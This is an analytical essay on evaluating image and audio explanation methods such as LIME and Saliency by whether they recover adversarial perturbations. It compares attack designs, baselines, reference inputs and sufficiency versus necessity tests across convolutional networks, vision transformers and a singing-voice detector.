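Every explainer had its highest label-flip rate on AlexNet and its second highest on VGG16. Hoedt and colleagues infer that explainers do somewhat better on simpler networks. That would matter in practice because people mostly use more complicated networks.

The results don't establish it, because the label-flip rate also depends on how easily the network's label changes. AlexNet classifies only 57% of the validation images correctly, compared with 72% for VGG16 and 76% to 77% for the others. A less accurate network is likely to have more images near the boundary between two classes, where part of the perturbation is enough to change the label. The attack on AlexNet could also change each pixel by twice as much as the attacks on the other networks.

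The explainers flipped many more labels on AlexNet than on Inception v3. This is probably mostly because AlexNet's labels flip more easily, not because the explanations work better on it. The explainers were only slightly ahead of the norm baseline on both networks, so the baseline must also have flipped many more labels on AlexNet. If AlexNet were easier to explain, the explainers should have been much further ahead of the baseline there than on Inception v3.

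Guided Backpropagation was the best gradient explainer on AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50 with both kinds of segments, but the worst on DenseNet161 with both. Differences in how easily the networks' labels flip can't explain this change in order, because they affect all explainers on a network. DenseNet161 feeds each layer's output directly into many later layers, and Guided Backpropagation's rule of dropping negative gradients may work badly with so many paths, but the paper doesn't test this. Someone who compared explainers only on VGG16 would therefore have chosen the worst gradient explainer for DenseNet161.

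### Finding the changed segments

Hoedt and colleagues also tested recovery on images after trimming each perturbation to its one, three or five largest pieces. This test is the closest to what the 2019 study measured, but here a perfect score is possible.

All thirteen explainers performed poorly. When only one segment of an image had been changed, they missed it in most images, and superpixels were only slightly easier to find than squares. The paper uses Inception v3 as its main example and gives further results in an appendix. It reports that results varied only slightly between settings and mentions one exception, AlexNet, for which superpixels were no easier to find than squares.

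Random guessing would find a single changed segment in about 6% of images with 16 squares and 9% with 11 superpixels. An explainer can miss most changed segments and still do much better than this, roughly as LIME did on the singing-voice detector. Part of the improvement with superpixels comes from having fewer segments, which would help guessing too. Segment size may again contribute. The norm tends to select large superpixels and LIME may also prefer them, so the two can agree without LIME having detected the change.

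When three or five segments were changed, the explainers tended to find between one and three of them. If five of 11 superpixels changed and an explainer picked five at random, it would find one, two or three of the changed ones in 92% of images. For five of 16 squares, the figure is 88%. Partial success is therefore very weak evidence that an explainer responded to the perturbation. Only finding all the changed segments would be impressive, and the explainers rarely did that.

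These results are compatible with those of Göpfert and colleagues, because an explainer can do better than scattered random pixels on average and still rank the wrong segment first in most pictures. Those wrong rankings matter more than the average to a person who wants to know why a network called a photograph of flowers a "wolf spider".

### Vision transformers

All of these networks are convolutional, which means they build up their answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and use a mechanism called attention to combine information from all of them. Nobody seems to have published either test on a vision transformer, so it is unknown whether the results carry over.

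Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) ran the nearest experiment, though for another purpose. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, they compared how easily an attacker can fool vision transformers and convolutional networks with an adversarial patch, a small square whose pixels the attacker can set to any value. They trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with the same settings as DeiT-small, a vision transformer of similar size and accuracy, so differences between the two probably come from their designs. A single 16 × 16 pixel patch fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images and ResNet-50 on 30.6%.

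They then computed Saliency maps for the wrong class and measured what share of each map's total lay inside the patch, and how often the patch contained the map's highest value:

| Network | Patch's share of the picture | Patch's share of the map | Highest value inside the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.5% | 0.55% | 0.25% |
| DeiT-small | 0.5% | 2.21% | 9.63% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.0% | 2.08% | 0.61% |
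| DeiT-small | 2.0% | 6.31% | 12.53% |

On ResNet-50, Saliency gave the patch almost exactly the share that its area alone would predict, so the map didn't help find the cause. On DeiT-small, it gave the patch three to four times that share, but the map's highest value was still outside the patch in about nine out of ten pictures. Gu and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the patch attracts the transformer's attention. The results also suggest that Saliency works poorly on both models, though better on this transformer than on this convolutional network.

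The attack may have made the patch harder than usual for Saliency to detect. The attack could run for up to 10,000 steps, and after so much optimisation another small change to the patch might hardly affect the score. Saliency measures the effect of small changes, so it could miss the patch even though removing the patch would restore the right answer. LIME would not have this problem, but the experiment didn't include it.

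Explainers that do well on convolutional networks may not do well on transformers. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested up to 13 explainers on ResNet-50 and seven newer networks that use attention, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures that come with outlines of the objects. For each network, they ranked the explainers by how often the highest value in the explainer's map lay in a box around the object. The average correlation between the rankings for any two networks was 0.35, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

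In that test a random pixel lands in the box 61% of the time, because the objects are large and mostly central. LIME scored 94% on ResNet-50 and 87% on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. Saliency fell from 82% to 65%, barely better than a random pixel. Smoothing also helped when Nishankar and colleagues instead measured how much of the map lay within the object's exact outline. VarGrad beat plain Saliency on all eight networks, which agrees with the gains on the newer networks in the 2022 test.

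But these scores measure only whether a map marks the object, and a network may have recognised the object by its surroundings. Nishankar and colleagues also tried a common faithfulness test that alters groups of pixels and checks whether the output changes as much as the map implies. Every explainer's average score on every network was between −0.07 and 0.09, and the differences between explainers were no larger than chance would produce. A localised attack on the same eight networks would give a clearer comparison and require no new technique, since PGD works on any network with gradients.

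## Why did explanations match the baseline on images but not on sound?

LIME flipped at least as many labels as the norm baseline on the image networks, but fewer on the singing-voice detector. The baseline picks the segments with the largest changes. Hoedt and colleagues conclude that explainers perform differently in different domains, and they sensibly recommend always comparing several. But their results don't show that the medium caused the difference, because the two tests also used different attacks. The attack on sound probably made the baseline harder to beat.

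### Two designs side by side

| | Singing-voice detector | ImageNet classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 2 | 1,000 |
| Target of the attack | the other class | a random wrong class |
| Attack | small steps, with a penalty on size | PGD, with no penalty |
| Unit attacked | a whole song | a single picture |
| Attack success | 28.4% (spectrogram), 60.5% (waveform) | over 99.6% |
| Segments per input | 20 rectangles | 16 squares or about 11 superpixels |
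| Segments in the plotted baseline comparison | rectangles | superpixels |
| LIME samples per explanation | 8,192 | 512 |
| Explainers | 1 | 13 |
| Networks | 1 | 5 |
| Inputs | at most 320 excerpts per attack | about 5,000 pictures per network |

Every row differs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the medium. Changing a single setting can change the outcome of such a test. Wickstrøm and colleagues scored three explainers on pictures of handwritten digits by altering pixels and measuring the network's response. Lower scores were better. When they altered the pixels with random noise, Saliency came first with 20.23 and LRP, which passes the class score backwards through the layers, came last with 25.19. When they blurred the pixels instead, LRP came first with 19.31.

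The number of LIME samples is unlikely to be the reason, because LIME had more samples per coefficient for sound than for images. Its formula for a spectrogram has 21 coefficients, one for each of the 20 rectangles plus a constant, which left about 390 samples per coefficient. For a picture cut into squares, there were about 30 per coefficient. Random variation should therefore have hurt LIME more on images.

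Praher and colleagues suspect that so many attacks on sound failed because each attack changed a whole song as a single file. The detector judges overlapping excerpts of 1.6 seconds, so one change can affect several excerpts at once. This should cause the most trouble where a voice enters or stops. Excerpts just before and just after that point share most of their frames, but the attack tries to turn one into "sing" and the other into "no sing". In the image test, each picture had its own perturbation.

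### When the size of a change predicts its effect

Neither paper explains why the baseline was stronger on sound. Judging from how the two attacks work, the most likely technical reason is the penalty on size.

In the spectrogram attack, the penalty stops a cell at about |δ_i| = α·|g_i|/2, where g_i is the slope of the loss and α its weight against the penalty. Steep cells therefore end up with larger changes than flat ones. For a whole segment, the straight-line approximation of the loss gives

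squared norm = Σ δ_i² = (α²/4)·Σ g_i²

reduction in loss = Σ |g_i|·|δ_i| = (α/2)·Σ g_i².

The reduction in loss is always 2/α times the squared norm. To the extent that the approximation holds, ranking the segments by norm also ranks them by effect, so no explainer could choose better segments than the baseline.

PGD has no penalty, so a pixel can keep moving until it reaches the bound ε. *How many perturbations break this model?*, a study of robustness, notes that strong attacks such as PGD nearly always use their whole budget. If every value in a segment of n values moves by the full ε, then

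squared norm = n·ε²

reduction in loss = ε·Σ |g_i|.

Now the norm depends only on the size of the segment, because Hoedt and colleagues define it as the sum of squared changes, without dividing by the number of pixels. All 16 squares of a picture would have the same norm, and the largest superpixel would always have the highest.

The following example has invented slopes but uses the α of 15 from the spectrogram attack and the ε of 0.05 from most of the image attacks:

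| Segment | Values | Slope of each | Squared norm with penalty | Reduction in loss | Squared norm with PGD | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.004 | 0.090 | 0.0120 | 0.25 | 0.020 |
| B | 100 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.0008 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| C | 300 | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.0023 | 0.75 | 0.015 |

With the penalty, the baseline picks A, which has by far the largest effect. With PGD, it picks C because C is the largest segment. It also can't distinguish A from B, although A has four times B's effect.

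A gradient explainer that averages the slopes within each segment would pick A under either attack. With PGD, it would then do slightly better than the baseline, much as the gradient explainers did on AlexNet and Inception v3. LIME could match the baseline simply because both tend to favour large superpixels.

The choice of attack also matters for methods that use the size of adversarial changes as an explanation. *Explaining Classifiers Using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, 2021) lists three common ways to measure how close an altered image is to the original: the largest change to any value, the sum of the absolute changes, and the square root of the sum of squared changes. Rahnama uses PGD with a limit on the third. Under that limit, the most efficient single step changes each pixel in proportion to its slope, so a large change again marks a pixel with a steep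 slope. Captum, the software library that Hoedt and colleagues used for their attack, limits the largest change by default.

### Complications

The penalty takes effect only after a number of steps. A spectrogram cell moves by 0.0005 per step, so the cells in B would need 15 steps to reach their resting point and those in A would need 60. If the attack succeeded within 15 steps, all three segments would have moved equally far per cell, as with PGD. Neither paper reports how many steps a typical attack took.

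PGD doesn't produce perfectly equal changes either. A pixel whose slope keeps changing sign moves back and forth and may end up near its clean value. A white pixel can't become brighter if the software keeps all values within the range of a normal image. So the norm may still contain some information about which pixels the attack kept pushing in the same direction.

Attacking whole songs should also weaken the baseline on sound, because the change in a cell depends partly on neighbouring excerpts. A change near the edge of one excerpt may be large because it lies in the middle of another.

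The penalty on individual cells can't be the whole explanation. The waveform attack applies its penalty to waveform samples, so the calculation above doesn't carry over to spectrogram cells. Yet when Praher and colleagues added back every segment with a positive LIME weight, the baseline's lead was larger with the waveform attack than with the spectrogram attack, whichever way the answer changed.

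A broader explanation may cover both attacks. The baseline should do well whenever some segments change much more than others, because larger changes to the network's input usually have larger effects. The penalty creates such differences, and so does the logarithm in the spectrogram, which enlarges changes to quiet passages.

This would be easy to check, because the image code from Hoedt and colleagues stores the altered pictures, and anyone who runs it can compute the norm of every segment without running an explainer. If the 16 squares of a typical picture have nearly equal norms, the baseline was close to choosing squares at random. If the norms differ as much as they do on sound, the account is wrong.

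### Cutting up a sound

For sound, LIME used only rectangular segments, which may also have contributed. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) compares many versions of explainers that hide parts of an image. How they divided the image and softened the edges of the hidden parts affected the quality of the explanations more than the choice of explainer did.

These rectangles split up sung notes. If the detector's 80 frequency bands run up to 8,000 Hz, the boundaries between the four rows of rectangles lie near 600, 1,800 and 4,000 Hz. A note sung at 220 Hz then has its fundamental and first overtone in the lowest row, its next six overtones in the second row, and higher overtones in the rows above.

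LIME's linear formula handles such divided evidence badly. Suppose the detector recognises the voice from either of two rectangles, and its output falls by 0.6 only if both are hidden. If half of all rectangles are hidden in a typical copy, hiding one of the two lowers the output by 0.3 on average, because the other is still visible half the time. A third rectangle that lowers the output by 0.4 on its own would rank above both. The norm baseline avoids this because it never hides anything. Photographs also contain such duplicates, for example two ears, so the difference between images and sound is one of degree.

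The filler LIME uses to replace a rectangle is a further difficulty. Silencing one rectangle of a loud mix removes every instrument there and leaves abrupt edges that no ordinary recording has. The mean value, which Praher and colleagues used, lowers the energy of a loud rectangle and raises the energy of a quiet one. With either filler, LIME replaces the music along with the perturbation, often changing a cell by several times as much as the attack could.

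Images have the same problem of scale, so that problem alone doesn't explain why LIME did worse on sound. But image explainers have fillers that could reduce it, and Ademi and Noppel (2026) list grey, black, a blurred patch and the segment's own mean. Blurring a patch removes much of the fine adversarial noise and keeps the rough colours, so the change in the output would depend more on the noise. Hoedt and colleagues specify the LIME filler only for sound, so it is hard to judge whether the choice of filler gave images an advantage.

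A different explainer has had some success with sound. Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2018) tested it on a singing-voice detector. It reconstructs an input from the network's internal values and uses the result to locate the influential region. When they kept only that region, the detector gave the same answer in more than 80% of the cases they sampled from two datasets. This was an easier test than recovering an adversarial change, because the excerpts were ordinary music and the detector had only two possible answers.

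### A change laid out along frequency

The right way to cut up a sound also depends on the attack. Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, presented in 2026, attack with a band-pass filter. The filter has one factor h_i for each frequency band i, and the attack multiplies the whole band by that factor from the first frame to the last. All factors start at 1, which leaves the sound unchanged. The attack then repeats the update

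h_i ← clip( h_i + η·sign( Σ_j ∂L/∂x_ij ) ),

where x_ij is the value in band i at frame j, L is the loss for the correct class, and clipping keeps each factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. This is PGD with the slopes added up over time.

The attack can adjust only 128 values for PaSST, a transformer for spectrograms, and 64 for CNN14, a convolutional network, while the singing-voice attack could change 9,200 cells separately. Even so, Dettmer and colleagues found that the attack considerably reduced accuracy on environmental sounds, spoken words and musical instruments. It significantly outperformed a random search for filters in five of the six combinations of network and dataset.

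Suppose such a filter changes only one band of the singing-voice detector's input. It would alter all five rectangles in that row, so an explanation limited to three rectangles couldn't name them all, however good the explainer was. If an evaluator used horizontal strips as segments instead, one strip would contain the entire change. But strips would be just as unsuitable for an attack confined to a short moment. *MAIA* describes an attack closer to that kind. It queries the classifier to find the influential segments of a piece of music, first coarsely and then finely, and rebuilds only those segments. This search resembles what LIME does, so a test built on the attack could favour LIME.

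The filter also shows that the norm depends on the scale of the spectrogram. A factor of 1.1 adds 10 to a cell with an energy of 100 and 0.1 to a cell with an energy of 1. After the logarithm, it adds about 0.095 to both. The norm baseline would pick the loudest moments on the linear scale but could not rank moments on the logarithmic scale. Two evaluators who use different scales could therefore get a strong and a weak baseline from the same sound and attack.

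### What a controlled comparison needs

A controlled comparison would use both attacks in both media. The possible reasons then predict different results for LIME relative to the norm baseline:

| Test | If the attack is the reason | If the medium is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, penalty on size | below | below |
| Sound, PGD | about level | below |
| Images, penalty on size | below | about level |
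| Images, PGD | about level | about level |

The existing results roughly fill in the first and last rows, where the predictions agree. Results for the two middle rows would answer the question, although they could be mixed. The evaluator should attack each excerpt separately, as with images, and run both attacks for the same number of steps after each first succeeds, so that the penalty has time to take effect.

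The share of segments also has to match between images and sound. Three rectangles cover only 15% of a spectrogram, while three squares or superpixels cover a larger share of a picture. Cutting pictures into 20 equal rectangles would remove both this difference and the effect of area. A separate test could then use superpixels.

The evaluator could match the number of classes by comparing only two of an image network's 1,000 scores, those for the original class and the target. A label would count as flipped when the target's score is higher, so a change to some third class would no longer count. Alternatively, the sound test could use a classifier with more classes. Dettmer and colleagues used environmental sounds with 50 classes, which an evaluator could match by choosing 50 ImageNet classes.

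The image and sound tests both need several explainers. Gradient explainers work on spectrograms as well as pictures, so the sound test doesn't have to depend on LIME. Both tests also need randomly chosen segments as a second baseline, because the norm baseline may be nearly perfect under one attack and nearly random under another.

A third baseline could rank segments by Σ g_i·δ_i, a linear estimate of how much each segment's perturbation changes the loss. In the example above, it would pick A under both attacks. It would still be an approximation, but its strength would depend much less on whether the attack penalises large perturbations.

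## Is the changed region really the cause?

The recovery rate and the Jaccard index count only the changed segments as correct. Praher and colleagues write in their introduction that they know from the perturbation exactly what caused the error, but in their abstract they call the changed parts only "potentially responsible". The cautious wording is better, because a classifier computes its answer from the whole input, and most of that input is still the original photograph or music.

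### A true explanation that scores zero

Suppose that a class wins when its score passes 0.50, and that the score is simply the sum of what two segments contribute. An attack aimed at this class changes segment 2 and leaves segment 1 alone:

| | Contribution before the attack | Contribution after it | Drop in the score when LIME hides the segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
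| Segment 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.55 | |

The numbers are invented, and the filler contributes nothing. LIME's formula for the attacked input is

g(z') = 0.40·z₁ + 0.15·z₂.

The explanation reproduces the classifier perfectly, so its fidelity score is 1. It correctly ranks segment 1 first, since the class score would be only 0.15 without that segment. But the evaluation counts segment 2 as the right answer, so the recovery rate is 0%. The explanation also fails on label-flip rate, because segment 1 contains no perturbation to add to the clean input and the score stays at 0.45.

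LIME found what supports the answer now, while the evaluator was looking for what changed the answer. Sarpong and Commey list the reference, the input with which an explainer compares the actual one, among the choices that give an attribution its meaning. In notation close to theirs, the comparison is

v(S) = f(x inside S, r everywhere else),

where S is a set of segments, x is the attacked input and r is the reference. With LIME's filler as r, v is 0.40 for segment 1 and 0.15 for segment 2. With the clean input as r, it is 0.45 for segment 1 and 0.55 for segment 2. LIME works with the filler, but the label-flip rate grades it with the clean input.

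Göpfert and colleagues expected something like this, because their attack only moves the prediction from one label to another, and untouched pixels can contribute to both. They hoped that a better understanding of how labels relate would lead to an answer key in which untouched pixels contribute less.

The changed segment is less likely to be the largest contributor if the clean input was already close to the threshold of 0.50. Let s be the clean score of the target class, and suppose that the segments' contributions add up to the score and none is negative. An attack on one segment has to add more than 0.50 − s, and no other segment can contribute more than s. So if s is 0.25 or less, the changed segment always ranks first. If s is 0.45, the attack needs to add only slightly more than 0.05, and LIME may well rank an untouched segment higher.

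The tests with one changed segment probably contain many such inputs, so an evaluator could sort the results by clean score. If LIME missed the changed segment mainly when the clean score was near the threshold, the difference in reference would be a likely reason for the misses.

### Enough for the error, or needed for it

A set of segments is sufficient for an answer if the classifier still gives that answer when the reference replaces everything else. It is necessary if the answer changes when the reference replaces only that set. The label-flip rate tests sufficiency with the clean input as the reference, because the evaluator adds only the chosen pieces of the perturbation to the clean input. The evaluator would test necessity by starting from the attacked input and removing the perturbation from the chosen segments. None of the three adversarial studies reports a necessity test.

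The two tests can disagree. In the earlier example with segments A to D, the full perturbation raises the detector's score from 0.40 to 0.54, past the threshold of 0.51:

| Marked segments | Score with the perturbation only there | Sufficient? | Score with the perturbation everywhere else | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.53 | yes | 0.41 | yes |
| A and C | 0.50 | no | 0.44 | yes |
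| B and C | 0.47 | no | 0.47 | yes |
| C and D | 0.41 | no | 0.53 | no |

An explanation that marks A and C fails the label-flip test, but it would still be useful to someone who wants to repair the input, because undoing the changes in A and C would correct the error. However, this test of necessity is easy to pass here. Five of the six possible pairs pass it because the full perturbation takes the score only 0.03 past the threshold. Attacks that stop at their first success tend to produce such small margins, so an evaluator who tests necessity should also report how often randomly chosen segments pass.

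The distinction also affects the recovery results for several segments. A single changed segment is both sufficient and necessary for the error, but when an excerpt has three, some may be superfluous. Hoedt and colleagues had 52 excerpts in which the largest piece of the perturbation was enough, 146 in which the largest three were, and 215 in which the largest five were. If nearly all the excerpts in the smaller groups also appear in the larger ones, about a third of the excerpts with three changed segments needed only one of them, and about two thirds of those with five needed at most three. An explainer that correctly left out a superfluous segment still scored lower. LIME's failure to find all three or all five is therefore weak evidence against it, but this doesn't account for its misses when only one segment was changed.

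### Looking for sufficient and necessary sounds

*I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues* presents FreqReX, a program that searches for sufficient and necessary parts without starting from an attack. It splits a recording into its frequencies, deletes different combinations of them, and checks which reduced versions the classifier still puts in the original class. A frequency has a responsibility of 1/n if the smallest sufficient set that contains it has n members, so a frequency that is sufficient on its own has a responsibility of 1.

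Testing every subset of the 240,000 frequencies is infeasible, so the program estimates these values. It then adds frequencies to a set in order of responsibility until the classifier gives the original answer, which makes the set sufficient. It keeps adding frequencies until deleting the set from the full recording also changes the answer. The paper calls this larger set necessary, although its definition also requires the set to be sufficient.

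Adding a frequency can also switch the classifier's answer from the right class back to a wrong one. FreqReX therefore accepts a set of frequencies only if the answer stays the same for at least five steps and the classifier's confidence is at least half its confidence on the full recording.

The paper tests five networks that recognise musical genres. The average share of frequencies in a sufficient set ranged from 0.11% to 41.23%, depending on the network and the genre:

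| Genre | Lowest average among the five networks | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.11% | 2.22% |
| Blues | 0.26% | 6.27% |
| Disco | 7.93% | 41.23% |
| Rock | 10.51% | 40.39% |

A fixed number of segments is therefore unlikely to suit every decision. Three of 20 rectangles cover 15% of a spectrogram, which is more than any of the networks needed for classical music and less than four of them needed for rock. The comparison is rough because the frequencies in a sufficient set can be scattered, while a rectangle is a single block.

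To check that the frequencies matter, the paper changes the loudness of up to 1,000 of the most responsible ones until the classifier's answer changes. This worked for 48% to 82% of the recordings on the genre networks, and for 75% to 99% on three networks that recognise emotions in singing. The abstract reports that changing a single frequency was enough 58% of the time, but that figure is for one of the eight networks, and the others range from 9% to 79%. These figures seem to be shares of the successful attacks, not of all recordings, because on one network the share for five frequencies is 69% although only 55% of the attacks succeeded. Altering randomly chosen frequencies in the same way would show how much of the success is due to the search.

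Deleting a frequency needs no filler, which is an advantage over hiding a rectangle of an image. But the reduced recordings can be very unlike music. In the paper, three of the five networks still classified a mixture of the sufficient sets from 99 classical pieces as classical, although it doesn't sound like any genre to a person. A sufficient set shows what the network accepts as classical, but not necessarily what it relied on when the rest of the music was present.

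FreqReX also treats frequencies as independent, so it can delete the fundamental of a sung note and keep the overtones, which no singer could do. The paper describes this as reasonable because anyone can edit a digital signal that way. I think it is reasonable for claims about the network, but not for claims about how the network responds to real performances.

### When no single segment is the cause

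Pieces of a perturbation can depend on each other. Here are two invented cases in which the clean score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.50:

| | Only A changed | Only B changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B work only together | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| A and B duplicate each other | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

If two segments cause the error only when combined, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. Either segment is sufficient if they duplicate each other, but neither is necessary because the other remains when one is removed. In both cases, no single segment is "the" cause of the error.

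An attribution map has only one number for each segment, so it can't show whether two segments, A and B, work only together or duplicate each other. If they work only together, A adds 0.02 without B and 0.14 with it, an average of 0.08. If they duplicate each other, A adds 0.14 without B and 0.01 with it, an average of 0.075, so the two maps would look almost the same.

Every explainer fails a label-flip test with one segment if the pieces of the perturbation work only together, and a necessity test with one segment if they duplicate each other. An evaluator can find both kinds of excerpt by adding each piece to the clean input separately and comparing the sum of the effects with the joint effect. The sum is far below the joint effect if the pieces work only together (0.04 versus 0.16) and well above it if they duplicate each other (0.28 versus 0.15). With 20 segments, this takes about 20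 runs of the detector per excerpt.

### The clean input as the reference

LIME could use the clean input as its filler, which would give it the same reference as the evaluator. In the first example, replacing segment 1 with its clean version changes nothing, and replacing segment 2 lowers the score by 0.10. LIME then ranks segment 2 first, in agreement with the evaluator. Praher and colleagues tried three fillers, none of which was the clean excerpt.

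This makes the recovery test trivial. The clean and attacked inputs are identical outside the changed segments, so LIME would replace every unchanged segment with a copy of itself. If only one segment differs, the classifier's output can take only two values. LIME's formula then fits both exactly and gives every unchanged segment a coefficient of zero, so LIME would find the changed segment every time, however the classifier worked.

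Integrated Gradients has the same problem if the clean input replaces the black image as its baseline. The method multiplies each pixel's average slope by x_i − x'_i, the difference between the input and the baseline. For an unchanged pixel that difference is zero, so its importance is zero whatever its average slope. Even a network with random weights would give a perfect recovery rate, as long as the perturbation changed its score.

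The clean input is more useful as a reference when the perturbation covers the whole input, because a method can no longer find the changed region just by checking which segments are unchanged. Integrated Gradients would then divide the exact rise in the score, f(x) − f(x'), among all the pixels. This is the average of the linear estimate Σ g_i·δ_i along the path from the clean to the attacked input, so it should be more accurate than an estimate from a single point. LIME would rank the pieces of the perturbation by their effect on the score, and this kind of ranking scores well on the label-flip rate.

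Running LIME with both fillers would help explain its low label-flip rate for sound. If the clean filler raised the rate a lot, much of the failure would be due to the difference in reference. If it made little difference, the linear formula would be a more likely cause. Either way, the clean filler would not be practical for explaining predictions, because a user who has only the attacked input can't apply it.

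Another remedy is to keep the ordinary filler, explain the target class for both the clean and the attacked input, and subtract one explanation from the other. In the first example, subtracting LIME's coefficients for the clean input from those for the attacked one leaves 0 for segment 1 and 0.10 for segment 2. This may not always work, because LIME computes the two explanations separately, and in a real network a change in one segment can alter the effect of hiding another. The comparison would also help answer whether explanations of attacked inputs differ systematically from those of correctly classified ones, which Göpfert and colleagues left open.

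Cohen and colleagues accept both kinds of answer in their faithfulness score. They take the patches that an explainer ranks highest and repaint them with an image generator to look like the classifier's second choice. If the classifier switches to that class, they compute a map for the new picture. A pixel at the top of this map counts toward the score if it lies in the repainted patches, or if it was already at the top of the original picture's map for the same class.

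Under that rule, an explainer could get credit for either segment in the first example. The rule is lenient, because an explainer that produced the same map for both pictures would get full credit. Such an explainer can still fail the earlier step, which requires that repainting its patches change the classifier's answer.

### Trying every set of segments

With 20 segments, an evaluator can find the best possible label-flip rate by testing all 1,140 sets of three. A picture cut into 16 squares has 560 such sets, slightly more than the 512 samples that Hoedt and colleagues used for each LIME explanation.

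The same runs would show how often a random set of three flips the label, and whether an excerpt has several correct answers.

For sound, the norm baseline's estimated rate is at least 46%, so the best possible rate is at least that high. LIME's rate of about 37% is therefore at most about four fifths of the best possible rate. If the best possible rate were 90%, LIME's rate would be about two fifths of it.

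The number of possible sets grows quickly with their size. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten of 20 segments, and an exhaustive search over individual pixels is infeasible. The search also cannot determine which reference an explanation should use. It finds the sets that best explain what changed the classifier's answer, but finding what supports the current answer would require a different search.

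### Are faint patterns like ordinary causes?

Even if we knew exactly which region caused each decision, the results might not carry over to ordinary photographs and music. An adversarial perturbation is designed to exploit one network, and nothing in an ordinary recording was made for that purpose. LIME did find the shapes that people drew visibly on spectrograms, so it might miss faint noise and still find the voice or the ear that led to an ordinary decision.

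The tests also cover only inputs where the attack succeeded, which excludes hardly any images but many music excerpts. The classifier's answers for the excerpts that were tested are probably often close to the threshold, while an ordinary correct answer usually has a larger margin and more evidence behind it.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a reason to think that the difference is smaller than it looks. They argue that adversarial patterns work because networks use similar patterns to classify ordinary pictures. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label, that is, if

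E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over the data. The feature is also robust if it remains useful after the worst change δ that the attacker is allowed to make:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A useful but non-robust feature helps with ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse it with a change that people barely notice.

In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues attacked every training picture so that a network put it in a wrong class, then gave the picture that class as its label. To a person, a picture of a dog with the label "cat" simply looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. They did this for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and for a reduced version of ImageNet:

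| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked pictures, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked pictures, same target for the whole class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If every dog has the label "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call ordinary dogs cats and do worse than chance on the test. The new network in the last row still got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, so it must have learned mostly from the faint patterns, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

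If a network uses such patterns for ordinary decisions, a faithful explainer has to be able to find them, and one that fails on attacked pictures might also fail on ordinary ones. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful while networks rely on these features. Praher and colleagues describe a similar dilemma between explanations that reflect how the classifier works and those that use concepts familiar to people.

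The experiment shows that enough adversarial perturbations contain useful features for a new network to learn from the whole collection, but not that every perturbation contains one. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes, and mention that Nakkiran built some from which a new network can't learn to classify ordinary pictures. They also worked only with pictures, so their results don't show whether a singing-voice detector relies on faint patterns in ordinary music.

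*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the claim that these patterns are real features of the data, and notes that the feature datasets were extracted from supervised networks, which learn from labelled examples. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that a non-robust feature may respond to a small pattern that looks meaningless alone but is connected to a meaningful one. A faint change near a cat's ear might then affect some of the same features as the ear itself, which would make adversarial and natural causes less distinct.

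The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use such features themselves if they could recognise them. The answer matters for judging the classifier, but it matters less for judging an explainer, which should mark a pattern that drives the output even if the pattern is an artefact.

### Shared features and blind spots

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measure how often an attack uses features that other networks also rely on. They train four more networks in the same way as the attacked one but from different random starting weights, and average their outputs. If the perturbation changes this average too, it has probably altered a feature of the data. If it doesn't, it exploits a blind spot of one particular network, which they call an adversarial bug. The score is

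distance between the average outputs for the clean and attacked picture / typical distance for two ordinary pictures from the two classes.

A score of 1 means that the attack changes the other networks' output as much as swapping in a real picture of the target class would. A score near 0 means that they barely respond. The following figures are the shares of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a score below 0.10, for a network with ordinary training and for one with adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify attacked pictures correctly:

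| Largest change to a pixel | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

Ilyas and colleagues' argument therefore applies much better to strong attacks than to weak ones. For most of their image networks, Hoedt and colleagues limited the change to 0.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about 13/255, and bugs should be rare. If the limit applies after the usual rescaling of ImageNet pictures, it is only about 3/255, and bugs could be common. In either case, the exact shares may differ because CIFAR-10 pictures are much smaller than ImageNet pictures.

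This would be easy to check for the singing-voice detector. Praher and colleagues trained it five times to measure its average error, so they already had four other networks with the same design. Running these on the attacked excerpts would show which perturbations affect only the attacked network (bugs) and which also affect the others (shared features). An evaluator could then report LIME's recovery rate separately for each group.

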